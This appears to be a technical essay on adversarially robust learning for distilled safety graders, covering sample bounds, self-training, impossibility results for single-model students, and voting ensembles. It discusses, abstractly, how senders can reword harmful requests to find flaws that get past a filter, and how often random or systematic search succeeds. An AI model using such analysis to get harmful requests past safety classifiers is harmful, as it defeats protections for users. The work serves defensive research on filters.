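For the Gaussian clouds, robustness multiplies the number of training examples needed by 100, but the result is still far below the worst case. Robustness can also increase the number needed on any other distribution where ordinary learning is easy. The increase can remove some or all of the advantage of an easy problem, but it can't raise the number above the worst-case bound by more than a constant factor.

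A number of examples proportional to n is enough to learn a linear rule with n features. At the end of their 2018 paper, Schmidt and colleagues asked whether that many would still be enough if an adversary could perturb the test inputs. The 2026 theorems show that it is, for every perturbation set, if the learner may return a vote of linear rules.

For a real grader, the gap on easy distributions probably matters more than the worst case. The word-counting student of da Cruz Filho and colleagues came close to its teacher's F1 score with 75,022 examples, while the realizable formula gives 20 million. A robust version of that student might need only slightly more examples, or it might need millions. The theorems allow an increase of more than 250 times, and only measurements on real prompts could narrow that range.

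Extra data can also widen the gap between robust and standard training on ordinary inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared the two on Gaussian and Bernoulli data, using the loss on unaltered test inputs. In the Gaussian model, the robust classifier always did at least slightly worse on average. Against a weak adversary, its disadvantage grew with the first few examples and shrank later. If the adversary could move each coordinate by more than that coordinate's class average, the disadvantage kept growing no matter how much data was added. Their loss is a linear score, not an error rate, so the result doesn't translate directly into disagreements, but it is still a reason to keep measuring average disagreement while training for robustness.

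### What unlabelled inputs add

Much of the extra data that robustness needs can come without labels. To see why, suppose that some edit z of a message x gets a verdict other than g(x) from the student. Either the student was already wrong on x, or its verdict changed between x and z. Therefore

robust risk ≤ average disagreement + prediction change.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used this split to separate what requires labelled data from what doesn't. Estimating the average disagreement requires labels, but prediction change depends only on the student's own verdicts, so developers can measure and reduce it on unlabelled messages. The average disagreement term also rules out a student that avoids prediction change by giving every message the same verdict.

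However, the inequality does not bound robust disagreement, which can be high even when both terms on the right are low, as in the earlier example with 100 features.

Zhai and colleagues also showed that, for the Gaussian clouds, one labelled example is enough if the learner has on the order of n unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs vary most along the line joining the two centres, so the learner can find that line without labels. The single label then determines which end is +1.

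*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar result with fewer inputs, using a method called self-training. A learner trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a final classifier on those newly labelled inputs. In the Gaussian model, this requires on the order of √n unlabelled inputs, the same growth as with real labels, though the constants in the proofs differ by a factor of 72.

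An average error of one third is good enough for the intermediate classifier, because the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones and averaging over many inputs removes the noise.

For images, Carmon and colleagues used the same steps but trained the final network to resist altered inputs. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones. Under the strongest attack they tried, the network labelled 62.5% of test images correctly, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method trained without the extra images. The extra images helped against attack only because the training method used altered inputs. A network trained on the same images without altered inputs labelled 96.4% of ordinary test images correctly, but none under attack.

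The labels on the extra examples added little. On the house-number images, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra examples and still gained 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Using the true labels would have added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) found a similar result on CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones gave over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images.

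*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) extends the idea from particular models to all distributions. It uses a smaller variant of the VC dimension, here called d_U, which is the size of the largest set of messages that the class can label in every possible way while giving every permitted edit of a message the same label as the message. In the realizable case, about d_U/ε labelled examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total number of inputs, labelled or not, stays about as large as in fully labelled robust learning.

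Their learner works in three steps:

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled examples. During this step, a candidate from the class counts as wrong on any message where its verdict changes under a permitted edit. This lowers the complexity of the class from d to d_U.
2. It uses that classifier to label the unlabelled messages. The labels are mostly right, although the classifier itself may not be robust.
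3. It runs a robust learner on the newly labelled messages.

In 2022, the last step required about d × d*/ε unlabelled messages. Using Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner in that step reduces the number to about d/ε.

The reduction in labels can be large. For linear rules on inputs of length at most 1, with an adversary who can move an input by up to γ, d_U is 1/γ², however many features there are. With 10,000 features and γ = 0.1, d_U is 100 while d is 10,001. For ε = δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs about 10,500 labels and a million inputs.

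The guarantee is weaker in the agnostic case. If the best classifier in the class has a robust risk of 5%, the method of Attias and colleagues guarantees about 15% plus ε with this smaller number of labels. They also proved that, for some problems, no learner with only on the order of d_U labels can guarantee much less than 1.5 times the best robust risk. Getting within ε of the best can require many more labels, even for a learner that knows exactly how often every input occurs.

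### Why this suits distillation

Distillation resembles the last stage of self-training, with the grader in place of the intermediate classifier. The grader's labels are better than that classifier's because they are the verdicts the student is supposed to reproduce. A developer who can run the grader on every available message therefore doesn't need to make do with fewer labels, and avoids the agnostic penalty for doing so. At the 3.4 verdicts a second that da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured, labelling 10,500 messages would take about 50 minutes, and labelling a million would take about three and a half days.

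The saving matters more when the aim is to catch harm and the labels have to come from people. Annotators could label a small set of messages, and a classifier trained on those could label the rest. The saving also matters when the teacher writes out long reasoning before each verdict, or when a committee of graders votes on every message.

In both cases the student still needs about a million inputs, and they have to resemble the messages it will receive in use. The grader can give a verdict on any text, but the developer can't learn from that verdict how often people send the text. Carmon and colleagues calculated the effect of unrepresentative data in the Gaussian model by mixing in inputs that contain only noise. If half the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. If a tenth are relevant, the total is a hundred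 times as large.

Off-topic messages should do less damage in distillation, because the grader's verdicts on them are still correct examples of its behaviour. But they don't replace messages from D, since the guarantees apply only to the distribution the training inputs came from. Prompts from public datasets, for instance, could be very different from the messages a particular filter receives.

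## Why can a student restricted to one model class fail however much data it gets?

The 2026 learners return a vote of several classifiers, but a developer who distils a grader usually wants a single small network. Training then has to choose a classifier from one fixed class, which makes it a proper learner. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that this restriction alone can make robust learning impossible. They constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 and a perturbation set for every input. For any proper learner and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the learner has substantial robust risk, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust risk on that distribution.

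Without an adversary, this class would be easy to learn. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the classical formula gives a sample size of about 560 examples.

### Six requests with hidden flaws

A small version of the construction has six harmful requests, numbered 1 to 6. A sender can reword each request, but no two requests share a rewording, so the six perturbation sets are disjoint. The grader labels every request and rewording "unsafe", so its verdict is constant on each perturbation set and robust risk equals robust disagreement.

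The class contains 15 classifiers, one for each pair of requests. The classifier for requests 5 and 6, for example, outputs "safe" on one rewording of request 5 and one rewording of request 6, and "unsafe" on everything else. These two rewordings are its flaws. No two classifiers share a flaw, so each request's perturbation set contains five flaws, one for each pair that includes the request.

The VC dimension of this class is 1. A single flaw can get either label, depending on the classifier, but no two inputs can get all four combinations of labels. Two flaws of the same classifier always get the same label, two flaws of different classifiers never both get "safe", and an input that isn't a flaw always gets "unsafe".

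Now suppose that only four of the six requests ever turn up in use, all equally often. The classifier with its flaws in the two absent requests is perfect. The learner doesn't know which four requests are in use, and it sees only two examples. If these are requests 1 and 2, the other two could be any pair from the remaining four. Suppose the learner returns the classifier for requests 5 and 6, which has no flaws in anything seen so far. Its robust risk depends on which requests turn up:

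| Requests in use | Robust risk |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 25% |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 25% |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 25% |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | 25% |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 50% |

If the six cases are equally likely, the average is 25%. By symmetry, every other classifier without flaws in requests 1 and 2 has the same average. A classifier with a flaw in request 1 or 2 does worse, because that flaw always adds 25 percentage points, while a flaw in an unseen request adds 12.5 on average. If both examples are the same request, the best possible average rises to 30%.

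So whatever rule the learner follows, its expected robust risk averages at least 25% over all 15 possible sets of four requests. The expected robust risk must therefore be at least 25% for at least one of those sets.

The learner may fail even if it knows where every flaw is. It has to return one of the 15 classifiers, each of which has two flaws, and it doesn't know which two requests it can get wrong without failing. A vote of any three different members has no flaws, but the learner can't return that vote because it isn't in the class. The learners of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri can return such votes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

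### From two examples to any number

Twenty examples would almost certainly include all four requests in use, and so reveal the perfect classifier. Making the learner fail with more examples requires a larger class. For a learner with m examples, Montasser and colleagues used 3m inputs, of which 2m are in use, and classifiers that each have flaws in exactly m inputs. The learner sees at most half of the inputs in use. If the classifier it picks has a flaw in an unseen input, that input has at least an even chance of being in use, so the expected robust risk is again at least 1/4 for some choice of the 2m inputs.

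An average of 1/4 could in principle come from a few very bad training sets. To rule this out, let p be the probability that the robust risk exceeds 1/8. The risk is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/8 in all others, so

1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

The general lemma is therefore that the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the training examples. These constants are loose. For instance, with 1,000 examples, even the best proper learner has an expected robust risk of about 27% when the inputs in use are chosen at random.

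The last step joins the classes for every value of m into one. Each value gets its own group of inputs, and a classifier built for one group mislabels the unedited inputs of all the others, so it is no help there. The VC dimension of the joined class is still at most 1. Whatever number of examples a developer chooses, the learner fails on the group built for that number, so no finite number guarantees a robust risk of at most 1/8 with confidence above 6/7.

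PAC learning requires a single sample size that works for every distribution and is fixed before the distribution is known. On any one distribution from the proof, a large enough sample would include every input in use, and RERM would then return a perfect classifier. But nobody could say in advance how large that sample must be.

### Why held-out agreement doesn't reveal the problem

All 15 classifiers label the six unedited requests correctly, so each has an average disagreement of zero with the grader. As with the rules about weapons and threats, they would all score the same on a held-out test, even though their robust disagreement ranges from 0% to 50%. Ordinary training on recorded verdicts therefore doesn't favor the one with 0% robust disagreement.

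A test that searches the permitted rewordings of fresh messages could find the flaws. But once a developer uses the results to choose a different student, those messages become training data, and the theorem applies to the larger sample.

The learner in this example lacks information about which requests turn up, and unlabelled messages can provide it. Raman, Subedi and Tewari, in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2023), cite a proof by Attias and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for proper robust learning if the learner is given the set of inputs that can occur. A company's message logs are only a partial substitute for that set, because new messages keep arriving that are not in any log.

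### Why training error stops being a guide

ERM works in ordinary learning because of uniform convergence. With enough examples, all classifiers in the class simultaneously have training errors close to their true errors, so the one with the lowest training error also has nearly the lowest true error. A finite VC dimension guarantees this for ordinary errors.

Robust errors depend on a different collection of functions. Each classifier has a robust loss function, which equals 1 on a labelled message if the classifier gives the wrong verdict on some permitted edit of it, and 0 otherwise. These functions form the robust loss class. Montasser explains that the VC dimension of this class, here called d_L, controls uniform convergence for robust errors.

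In the example with 15 classifiers, d is 1 but d_L is 2. Some classifier has flaws in both request 1 and request 2, others in only one of them, and others in neither. No classifier has flaws in three requests. In the version for m examples, d_L is m, and in the joined class it is infinite.

After m examples, at least m of the 2m inputs in use have not yet appeared. The class contains a classifier whose flaws are all in m of these unseen inputs, so its robust training error is zero but its robust risk is 50%. RERM may return this classifier, and so may adversarial training, even if it works perfectly. The CIFAR-10 networks of Schmidt and colleagues had a similar gap between their error on altered training images and their error on altered test images. The theorem gives one way such a gap can arise, but it doesn't show that this was the cause in those networks.

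If d_L is finite, RERM is a successful robust learner, and the number of examples it needs is proportional to d_L. A version of this condition also applies to robust disagreement, for which *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) defines a loss that equals 1 if the student and the grader differ anywhere within a fixed distance of x. If the class of these losses has finite VC dimension, then with enough examples, a student that agrees with the grader everywhere within that distance of each training message will have low robust disagreement. But finding such a student again requires the grader's verdicts on the edits.

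### Which students the theorem applies to

The theorem shows only that some classes fail. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the problem occurs for any specific neural network architecture.

For a small network of fixed architecture, the class is every function the network can compute under some setting of its weights. A vote of three such networks will usually lie outside that class, although a larger network could contain all three. Whether a learner is proper therefore depends on the network size the developer chose.

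Strictly speaking, no real network can fail at every sample size. Computers store weights with limited precision, so an architecture has a finite number N of possible students. A student whose robust risk exceeds ε makes no robust errors on m training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. In the realizable case, RERM therefore succeeds with

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples.

But N is enormous. If each weight takes 16 bits, the 150-million-parameter student of Jeon and colleagues has up to 2 to the power of 2.4 billion possible weight settings. With ε and δ both equal to 0.01, the formula gives about 170 billion examples. The grader of da Cruz Filho and colleagues would take more than 1,500 years to label them.

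Limiting message length gives a more useful guarantee because it makes the number of possible edits finite. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) uses a lemma of Attias and colleagues for this case. If no message has more than k permitted edits and the class has VC dimension d, then d_L is at most about d log(k). RERM is therefore a proper robust learner for every class with finite VC dimension, and in the realizable case about d log(k)/ε examples are enough, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

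With 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings, a proper learner could therefore need roughly 200 times as many examples as a learner that returns a vote. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners can't always avoid a factor of log(k). Their construction requires a separate flaw in a perturbation set for every classifier that fails on that set, and 10⁹⁰ edits allow m to reach about 110. So for text of limited length, restricting a learner to one class can greatly increase the number of examples it needs to learn robustly, but doesn't make robust learning impossible.

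The theorem also depends on the combination of perturbation sets and model class. If a sender can move an input by up to a fixed distance in any direction, RERM learns linear rules on n features robustly with about n/ε² examples, the same as in ordinary agnostic learning. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) proves that with other perturbation sets, every proper learner can fail for linear rules whose boundary passes within some fixed distance of the origin.

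Their proof uses a sphere around the origin with a radius slightly larger than that distance. The boundary of every rule in the class cuts through the sphere, so no rule gives the whole sphere the correct label. The six-input version divides the sphere into 15 regions, one for each pair of inputs, and the sender can move an input into any region whose pair includes it. Every rule mislabels part of at least one region, so it has flaws for at least two inputs. A rule that cuts off only a small cap inside one region has flaws for exactly two. This reproduces the example of the six requests with ordinary linear rules.

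Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider such perturbation sets unlikely to occur in practice. But sets of paraphrases are not balls either, so the good result for fixed distances doesn't necessarily apply to text.

### When one member can replace a vote

A class has a proper robust learner for every perturbation set, however large, if some member of the class can always match the majority vote of any collection of members wherever the vote is lopsided enough. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) introduced the projection number, k_p, to measure how lopsided the vote must be. It is the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class (repeats allowed), some member of the class agrees with the majority on every input where fewer than 1/k of the collection dissents.

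For thresholds, k_p is 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is itself a threshold, at the median cut-off. For the 15 classifiers, k_p is 15. The majority vote of all 15 is "unsafe" on every input, but each classifier differs from that vote on its own two flaws, where the other 14 output "unsafe". For the joined class, k_p is infinite.

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a class with a finite projection number has a proper robust learner that needs, up to a constant factor,

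(k_p × d × log(k_p) + log(1/δ)) / ε examples

in the realizable case. This holds for every perturbation set. The linear rules of Bhattacharjee and colleagues must therefore have an infinite projection number, since proper learning fails for them on some perturbation sets.

### Ignoring rare flaws

The flaws in the six-request example are single rewordings, which a sender would be very unlikely to hit by chance. Such flaws don't count under probabilistic robustness, which records an error on a message only if a random permitted edit of it gets the wrong verdict with probability greater than ρ.

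Raman and colleagues proved that even with this change, for every ρ below 1, some class of VC dimension at most 1 has no proper learner. Their earlier paper, *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* (2022), describes the construction. Every classifier in the class fails on the same share ρ of the edits of every message, which the definition allows. Each classifier also has a few flaws of its own, which push the affected messages over the limit.

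Proper learning becomes possible if the student only has to meet a looser standard than the classifiers it is compared with. Suppose the student may fail on a share ρ of the edits, while the benchmark is the lowest risk any classifier in the class achieves when no failures are allowed. RERM then succeeds with about d/(ρ²ε²) examples, ignoring logarithms and the term in δ. If ρ is 1%, that is 10,000 times the classical agnostic number.

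A gradual penalty also works, such as the share of edits that fail, divided by ρ and capped at 1. A slight increase in failing edits then changes the penalty only slightly, so private flaws can no longer turn a message from a success into a complete failure.

These guarantees are better suited to accidental rewording than to attacks. If 1% of possible endings get a harmful request past the student, a sender who tries endings at random needs about 100 attempts on average, and one who searches systematically may need fewer.

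### Allowing some tolerance

Another relaxation keeps the worst-case adversary but makes the benchmark easier to match. Under the definition in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), the student faces edits up to size r but only has to do about as well as the best member of the class would against slightly larger edits, up to (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance.

For this setting, Ashtiani and colleagues found a simple learner that is almost proper. In the realizable case, it works in two steps:

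1. It uses RERM to find a member of the class that withstands the larger edits of the training inputs.
2. When a new input arrives, it applies that classifier to all points within γr of the input and returns the majority verdict.

An isolated flaw can't decide this majority. A flaw large enough to decide it takes up a noticeable share of the larger perturbation set, so at least one of a finite set of well-spread test points will fall inside it. The proof can then use the bound for finite numbers of edits. The learner never has to construct those test points.

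The student that results is a smoothed version of a member, and usually not a member itself. For inputs with n coordinates, the number of examples is about

(d × (log(d) + n × log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

ignoring further logarithms. With d = 1,001, n = 1,000, a tolerance of 10%, and ε and δ both at 0.01, this comes to about 240 million, compared with about 100,000 for the voting learners of 2026. The advantage of the smoothed student is that it needs only one trained classifier.

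Tolerance doesn't make a fully proper learner possible in general. Ashtiani and colleagues proved this with another class of VC dimension 1, on the number line. Each classifier's flaws form sequences of points that converge to certain inputs, so a sender can reach a flaw from those inputs with an arbitrarily small edit. Tolerance, which compares edits of size r with slightly larger ones, therefore makes no difference.

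Classes without isolated flaws avoid this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a class regular if, roughly, every point lies in a ball whose points all get the same label. For such classes, RERM with tolerance is a proper learner for any perturbation sets of limited size.

These tolerance results treat edits as distances between points in space. The closest equivalent for text would be to run the student on several small rewordings of each message and return the majority verdict, but the theorems don't cover that procedure. It would also be slower, since Jeon and colleagues' student model would need 72 milliseconds to process 20 rewordings one after another, plus the time to produce them.

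## Why can a vote of several students succeed where each one fails?

A vote of students can succeed because the students may have flaws on different inputs. In the example with six requests, whenever a rewording fools one of the 15 classifiers, the other 14 label it correctly, so a vote of any three different classifiers has no flaws.

The students' errors can partly overlap. Even if every student mislabels some edit of a message x, the vote will label every edit of x correctly as long as fewer than half of the students mislabel any given edit.

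### One edit has to fool many students

For a message x and a collection of students, let

A(x) = the share of students that err on at least one edit in U(x), and

B(x) = the largest share of students that err on the same edit in U(x).

To compute A(x), we find the worst edit for each student and then average over the students. To compute B(x), we average over the students first and then find the worst edit, so B(x) can never exceed A(x). For each request in the example, five of the 15 classifiers have a flaw, but no two share the same one, so A(x) is 33% and B(x) is 6.7%.

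A student picked at random fails on x with probability A(x), because an adversary who knows which student it faces can search for a flaw particular to that student. A majority vote fails on x only if B(x) is at least one half.

Montasser proved that B(x) is usually small even when A(x) is not. Suppose many students each learn by RERM from their own fresh sample of m messages, and some member of the class has zero robust risk. Before training, fix one permitted edit for every possible message, and suppose senders always send it. The students then face an ordinary learning problem. RERM makes each student correct on all edits of its training messages, including the fixed ones, so classical theory limits the average error on the fixed edits of new messages to roughly d/m.

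This limit applies however the edits were fixed, so it also applies if the edit chosen for each message is the one that fools the most students. For a constant c, the result is

P[B(x) ≥ θ] ≤ c × d / (θ² × m).

A(x) has no such limit. In the class with no proper learner, for every m there is some distribution on which the average of A(x) is at least 25%.

But a developer has only one training set. Splitting it into N separate blocks would leave each student with m/N messages, so the total number needed would grow in proportion to N. The learners below avoid this by training students on overlapping parts of the data.

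### Getting many students from one training set

The 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues uses boosting, a method that builds a vote one member at a time and concentrates each new member on the mistakes of the earlier ones. It has four steps:

1. Use RERM to train a student on every group of about d training messages.
2. List every permitted edit of every training message, counting edits as one if they get the same verdicts from all these students and have the same correct label.
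3. Give each edit a weight, choose a student whose weighted error is below one third, shift weight towards the edits it got wrong, and repeat. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the chosen students are correct on each edit.
4. Draw about d* of the chosen students at random. With a suitable draw, their majority vote is still correct on every edit.

The guarantee comes from sample compression. Anyone who knows which d messages each student learned from can rebuild the whole vote from about d × d* messages. If a learner can rebuild its classifier from k of its m training messages, and the classifier makes no robust errors on any of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk is at most

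(k × ln(m) + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

With k = d × d*, this gives the product in the 2019 bound. The learner also needs on the order of m^d calls to RERM, each of which trains one student. With d = 10 and only m = 1,000 messages, that is about 10³⁰ training runs.

Montasser's 2026 learner replaces boosting with bagging, an older method that trains each member on a random resample of the data:

1. Pick a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1, and keep the first t messages.
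2. Draw t messages from these at random, with replacement. Some will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Train a student on the draw with RERM.
4. Repeat until there are on the order of d* + log(1/δ) students, and return their majority vote.

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a variant they call binomial bagging, which decides whether to keep each message by a fair coin flip:

1. For the first t messages, consider all 2^t ways the coin flips could turn out. Each one selects a subset.
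2. Train a student on every subset with RERM, and take the majority vote of all 2^t students.
3. Do this for every t from m/4 to m − 1, and return the majority vote of the resulting votes.

Nobody could train 2^t students, so a practical version would sample about d* + log(m/δ) subsets for each t. With 100,000 messages, t takes 75,000 values, which multiplies the number of students by 75,000. Montasser's learner avoids this by drawing a new t for each student. Both methods can train their students in parallel because the runs are independent, whereas boosting must finish each round before starting the next.

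### Why the vote makes few errors on new messages

In their proof for the realizable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove each of m labelled messages in turn, form the binomial vote on the other m − 1, and check whether the vote errs on any permitted edit of the removed message. They show that the number of messages on which the vote errs, q, is at most 60d, however large m is.

For each of these q messages, we pick one edit that the vote got wrong and call it the message's witness. We then consider 2^m students, one trained on each subset of the full set.

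**Many students err on many witnesses.** Half of the subsets omit a given message, and the students trained on them are the ones that voted when that message was removed. The vote was wrong on the witness, so at least half of those students err there, which is a quarter of all students. It follows that the average student errs on at least a quarter of the q witnesses. If s is the share of students that err on at least q/5 witnesses, the average student errs on at most a share s + (1 − s)/5 of them. So

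1/4 ≤ s + (1 − s)/5, which gives s ≥ 1/16.

**A student errs on a witness only if its training subset omitted that message.** RERM makes every student correct on all edits of the messages it trained on. If a student errs on r witnesses, its subset must therefore have omitted all r messages, and only one subset in 2^r does.

**Students can err in only a limited number of patterns.** A student could in principle err on any of 2^q combinations of witnesses. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits a class of VC dimension d to at most (eq/d)^d of these combinations when q is larger than d, where e is about 2.718.

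Each pattern with at least q/5 errors can come from at most a share 2^(−q/5) of the students, yet all such patterns together must account for at least a sixteenth of them. Therefore

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows much faster with q than the right. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so q has to be below 60. The same calculation gives the limit of 60d for larger d.

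This result extends to new messages. If m training messages and one new message are drawn from the same distribution, the new one is as likely as any other to be among the failures, so the vote's expected robust risk is at most 60d/(m + 1). For the class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails, the vote's expected robust risk is at most 1% with 6,000 training messages. With the same number of messages, any proper learner has an expected robust risk of at least 25% on some distribution.

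The proof uses only one witness per message, so it makes no difference whether a message has ten permitted edits or 10⁹⁰.

An expected risk of 1% still allows some training sets to give much worse results, so the learners use many values of t. If the final vote errs on an edit, at least half of the votes for the different values of t err on that same edit. The final vote's robust risk is therefore at most twice the average robust risk of those votes, and that average is reliably low.

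In the agnostic case, RERM may leave errors on the messages a student trained on, so the second step of the proof fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore score each message by the share of students that output "unsafe", average that score over a range of values of t, and use the last third of the messages to choose the cut-off with the fewest robust errors. A fixed cut-off of one half would ignore how close each vote was.

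### How many students the vote needs

Training a small random sample of students gives a good estimate of the share of all possible students that errs on one particular edit. But the estimate has to be good for every edit at once, because an adversary will look for an edit where the sampled students do unusually badly.

This is the uniform convergence problem with the roles exchanged. The students take the place of training examples, and the edits take the place of classifiers. The relevant measure of complexity is therefore the dual VC dimension, d*. To estimate the share of erring students to within τ on every edit, with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to sample on the order of

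(d* + log(1/η)) / τ² students.

Ordinary learning needs far fewer voters. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proves that in the realizable case, a learner needs the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor, if it splits its data into three equal blocks, trains one classifier to zero error on each block, and takes a majority vote.

Montasser proved that no such shortcut exists for robust learning in general. For every d and every number of examples, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls to RERM has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some realizable distribution. With d = 10, d* is 2,047, so a learner that makes 2,046 calls can still fail, no matter how much data the developer collects.

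The smallest case, with d = 1 and d* = 3, shows the reason. The class has many classifiers, and at most one of them errs on any given input. Suppose RERM has returned students A and B, and a sender can use these two rewordings, each of a different message:

| | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | unsafe | safe |
| Student A | safe | safe |
| Student B | unsafe | unsafe |
| Student C | unsafe | safe |

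Students A and B give the same pair of verdicts on both rewordings, so their verdicts can't be used to tell which rewording is unsafe. The construction shuffles the inputs separately for each group of messages, so training examples from other groups don't help either. With student C added, the majority vote is correct on both rewordings.

For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can err on the same input, which is 1,023 when d = 10. A vote of 2,046 students can therefore tie, but any 2,047 different students have a correct majority on every input. Their vote has zero robust risk, even though all classifiers but one fail on more than 99.9% of messages.

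The lower limit applies only to learners that get all their information about the class from the students RERM returns. Also, d* is not always so large. For linear classifiers it is about the same as d, so a linear rule on 1,000 features would need on the order of 1,000 voters.

The vote needs fewer students if each message has few permitted edits. Montasser's proof shows that, for nearly all messages, no permitted edit fools more than a quarter of the possible students. A vote of N randomly drawn students fails on such an edit only if at least half of them err on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for random samples, the probability of this is at most e^(−N/8). With k permitted edits, the chance that the vote fails on any of them is at most k × e^(−N/8), which is 1% or less once N reaches 8 × ln(100k). That is 60 students for the hand-written sets of up to 18 paraphrases, and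 about 1,700 for 10⁹⁰ endings.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires RERM to be exact, so that training on a message makes the student correct on every permitted edit of it. Adversarial training only corrects the edits that its attack finds. If the attack keeps missing the same kind of edit, most of the students may get those edits wrong, and then the vote will too. The CIFAR-10 networks of Schmidt and colleagues fitted their altered training images almost perfectly. Near-exact training may therefore be realistic for small pixel changes, but it is much harder to check for 10⁹⁰ endings.

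A developer can build a substitute for RERM from an ordinary learner by adding every permitted edit to the training set and boosting. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) that this method needs on the order of (log(m) + log(k))² ordinary training runs for m messages with k edits each. For 100,000 messages and 10⁹⁰ endings, that is about 48,000 runs, ignoring constants. They also proved that some dependence on log(k) is unavoidable for this approach. Storage is a bigger obstacle than the number of runs, because the method in its basic form has to store all the edits.

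The developer must also know the perturbation set U(x), but only for messages x in the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, call learners with this limited knowledge "local". They give a class on which every local learner fails, although a learner that knows U(x) for all messages needs no examples. That class has infinite VC dimension, so the failure doesn't contradict the guarantees for bagging. But those guarantees don't cover kinds of edits that the developer left out of the perturbation set.

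The realizable bound requires some student in the class to give the correct label on every permitted edit. For imitation, the grader's verdict must also stay constant on U(x). Suppose the grader labels x "safe" but labels a permitted edit z "unsafe". RERM trains every student that sees x to label z "safe" as well. Those students all disagree with the grader on z, so voting can't correct the error.

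### What a vote costs a distilled grader

These papers don't discuss distillation, so I am inferring the consequences for a distilled grader from their results. The most direct consequence is that using many students in a vote can cancel the savings that justified building a student.

Jeon and colleagues' student takes 3.6 milliseconds per conversation, while Llama Guard 4 takes 718. About 200 such students running one after another would take as long as Llama Guard 4, and a vote of 2,047 would take 7.4 seconds, roughly ten times as long. The production filter that has to answer nine in ten calls within 100 milliseconds would have time for 27 students.

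Running the students in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. One student processes about 187 times as many conversations a second as the grader, so a vote of more than about 187 students would process fewer than the grader. The 60 students that suffice for 18 paraphrases would use about a third of the grader's computation, but with so few paraphrases, a developer could also check each one directly.

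These figures depend on d*, whose exact value is unknown. For simple neural networks, the known upper bounds on d* are polynomials in d, and d is typically in the millions or more for a network with 150 million weights. The theorem therefore gives no usable number of voters for such a student. A vote of five or ten students might still remove many flaws in practice. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether combining adversarially trained networks by vote improves their robustness.

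### Compressing the vote into one student

Distilling again, with the vote as the teacher for a single small student, does not avoid the impossibility theorem if that student must come from the original class. The whole procedure, including the vote, still takes in training messages and returns a member of the class, so it is a proper learner and the theorem applies to it.

In the six-request example, the vote's verdicts don't show which requests never occur in use. A developer who compresses the vote therefore still has to guess which two flaws to accept, and the 25% limit still applies.

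For some classes, such as thresholds, the vote can be compressed into a single student because it is already a member of the class. More generally, Hanneke and Shaeiri compress the vote when the class has a finite projection number k_p. If the compressed student errs on an edit, at least 1/k_p of the voters also err on it. The counting proof still works with 1/k_p in place of one half, but its limit on the number of failures rises to the order of k_p × d × log(k_p).

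The student could also come from a larger class than the voters. The original theorem then no longer applies, but the larger class may have its own flaws that cause the same problem. However, a vote can be much simpler than its members. In the example, the vote is always "unsafe", and adding that one constant classifier to the class would solve the problem. Most neural networks can already produce a constant verdict, so the theorem is a reason to test the compressed student separately, but it isn't evidence that compression will fail for a particular network.

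### Many linear heads on one network

Voting could add very little computation if the students share one network. The network would turn each message into 1,000 numerical features, and each student would be a linear rule, called a head, applied to those features. With the network fixed, the class consists only of the linear heads, so both d and d* are at most about 1,000. A vote of 1,001 heads needs about a million multiplications per message, while a network with 150 million parameters needs roughly a hundred times as many for each token it reads.

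However, a vote can correct flaws in individual heads but not in the network that produces their features. If an edit gives a harmful message the same features as a harmless one, every head classifies both messages the same way, so no vote can separate them. More heads wouldn't help, because the guarantee compares the vote with the best single head on those features. Exact RERM would also have to account for every set of features that a permitted edit can produce, and for text, checking those is no easier than checking the edits themselves.

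## Does it help that the grader can be asked about any input?

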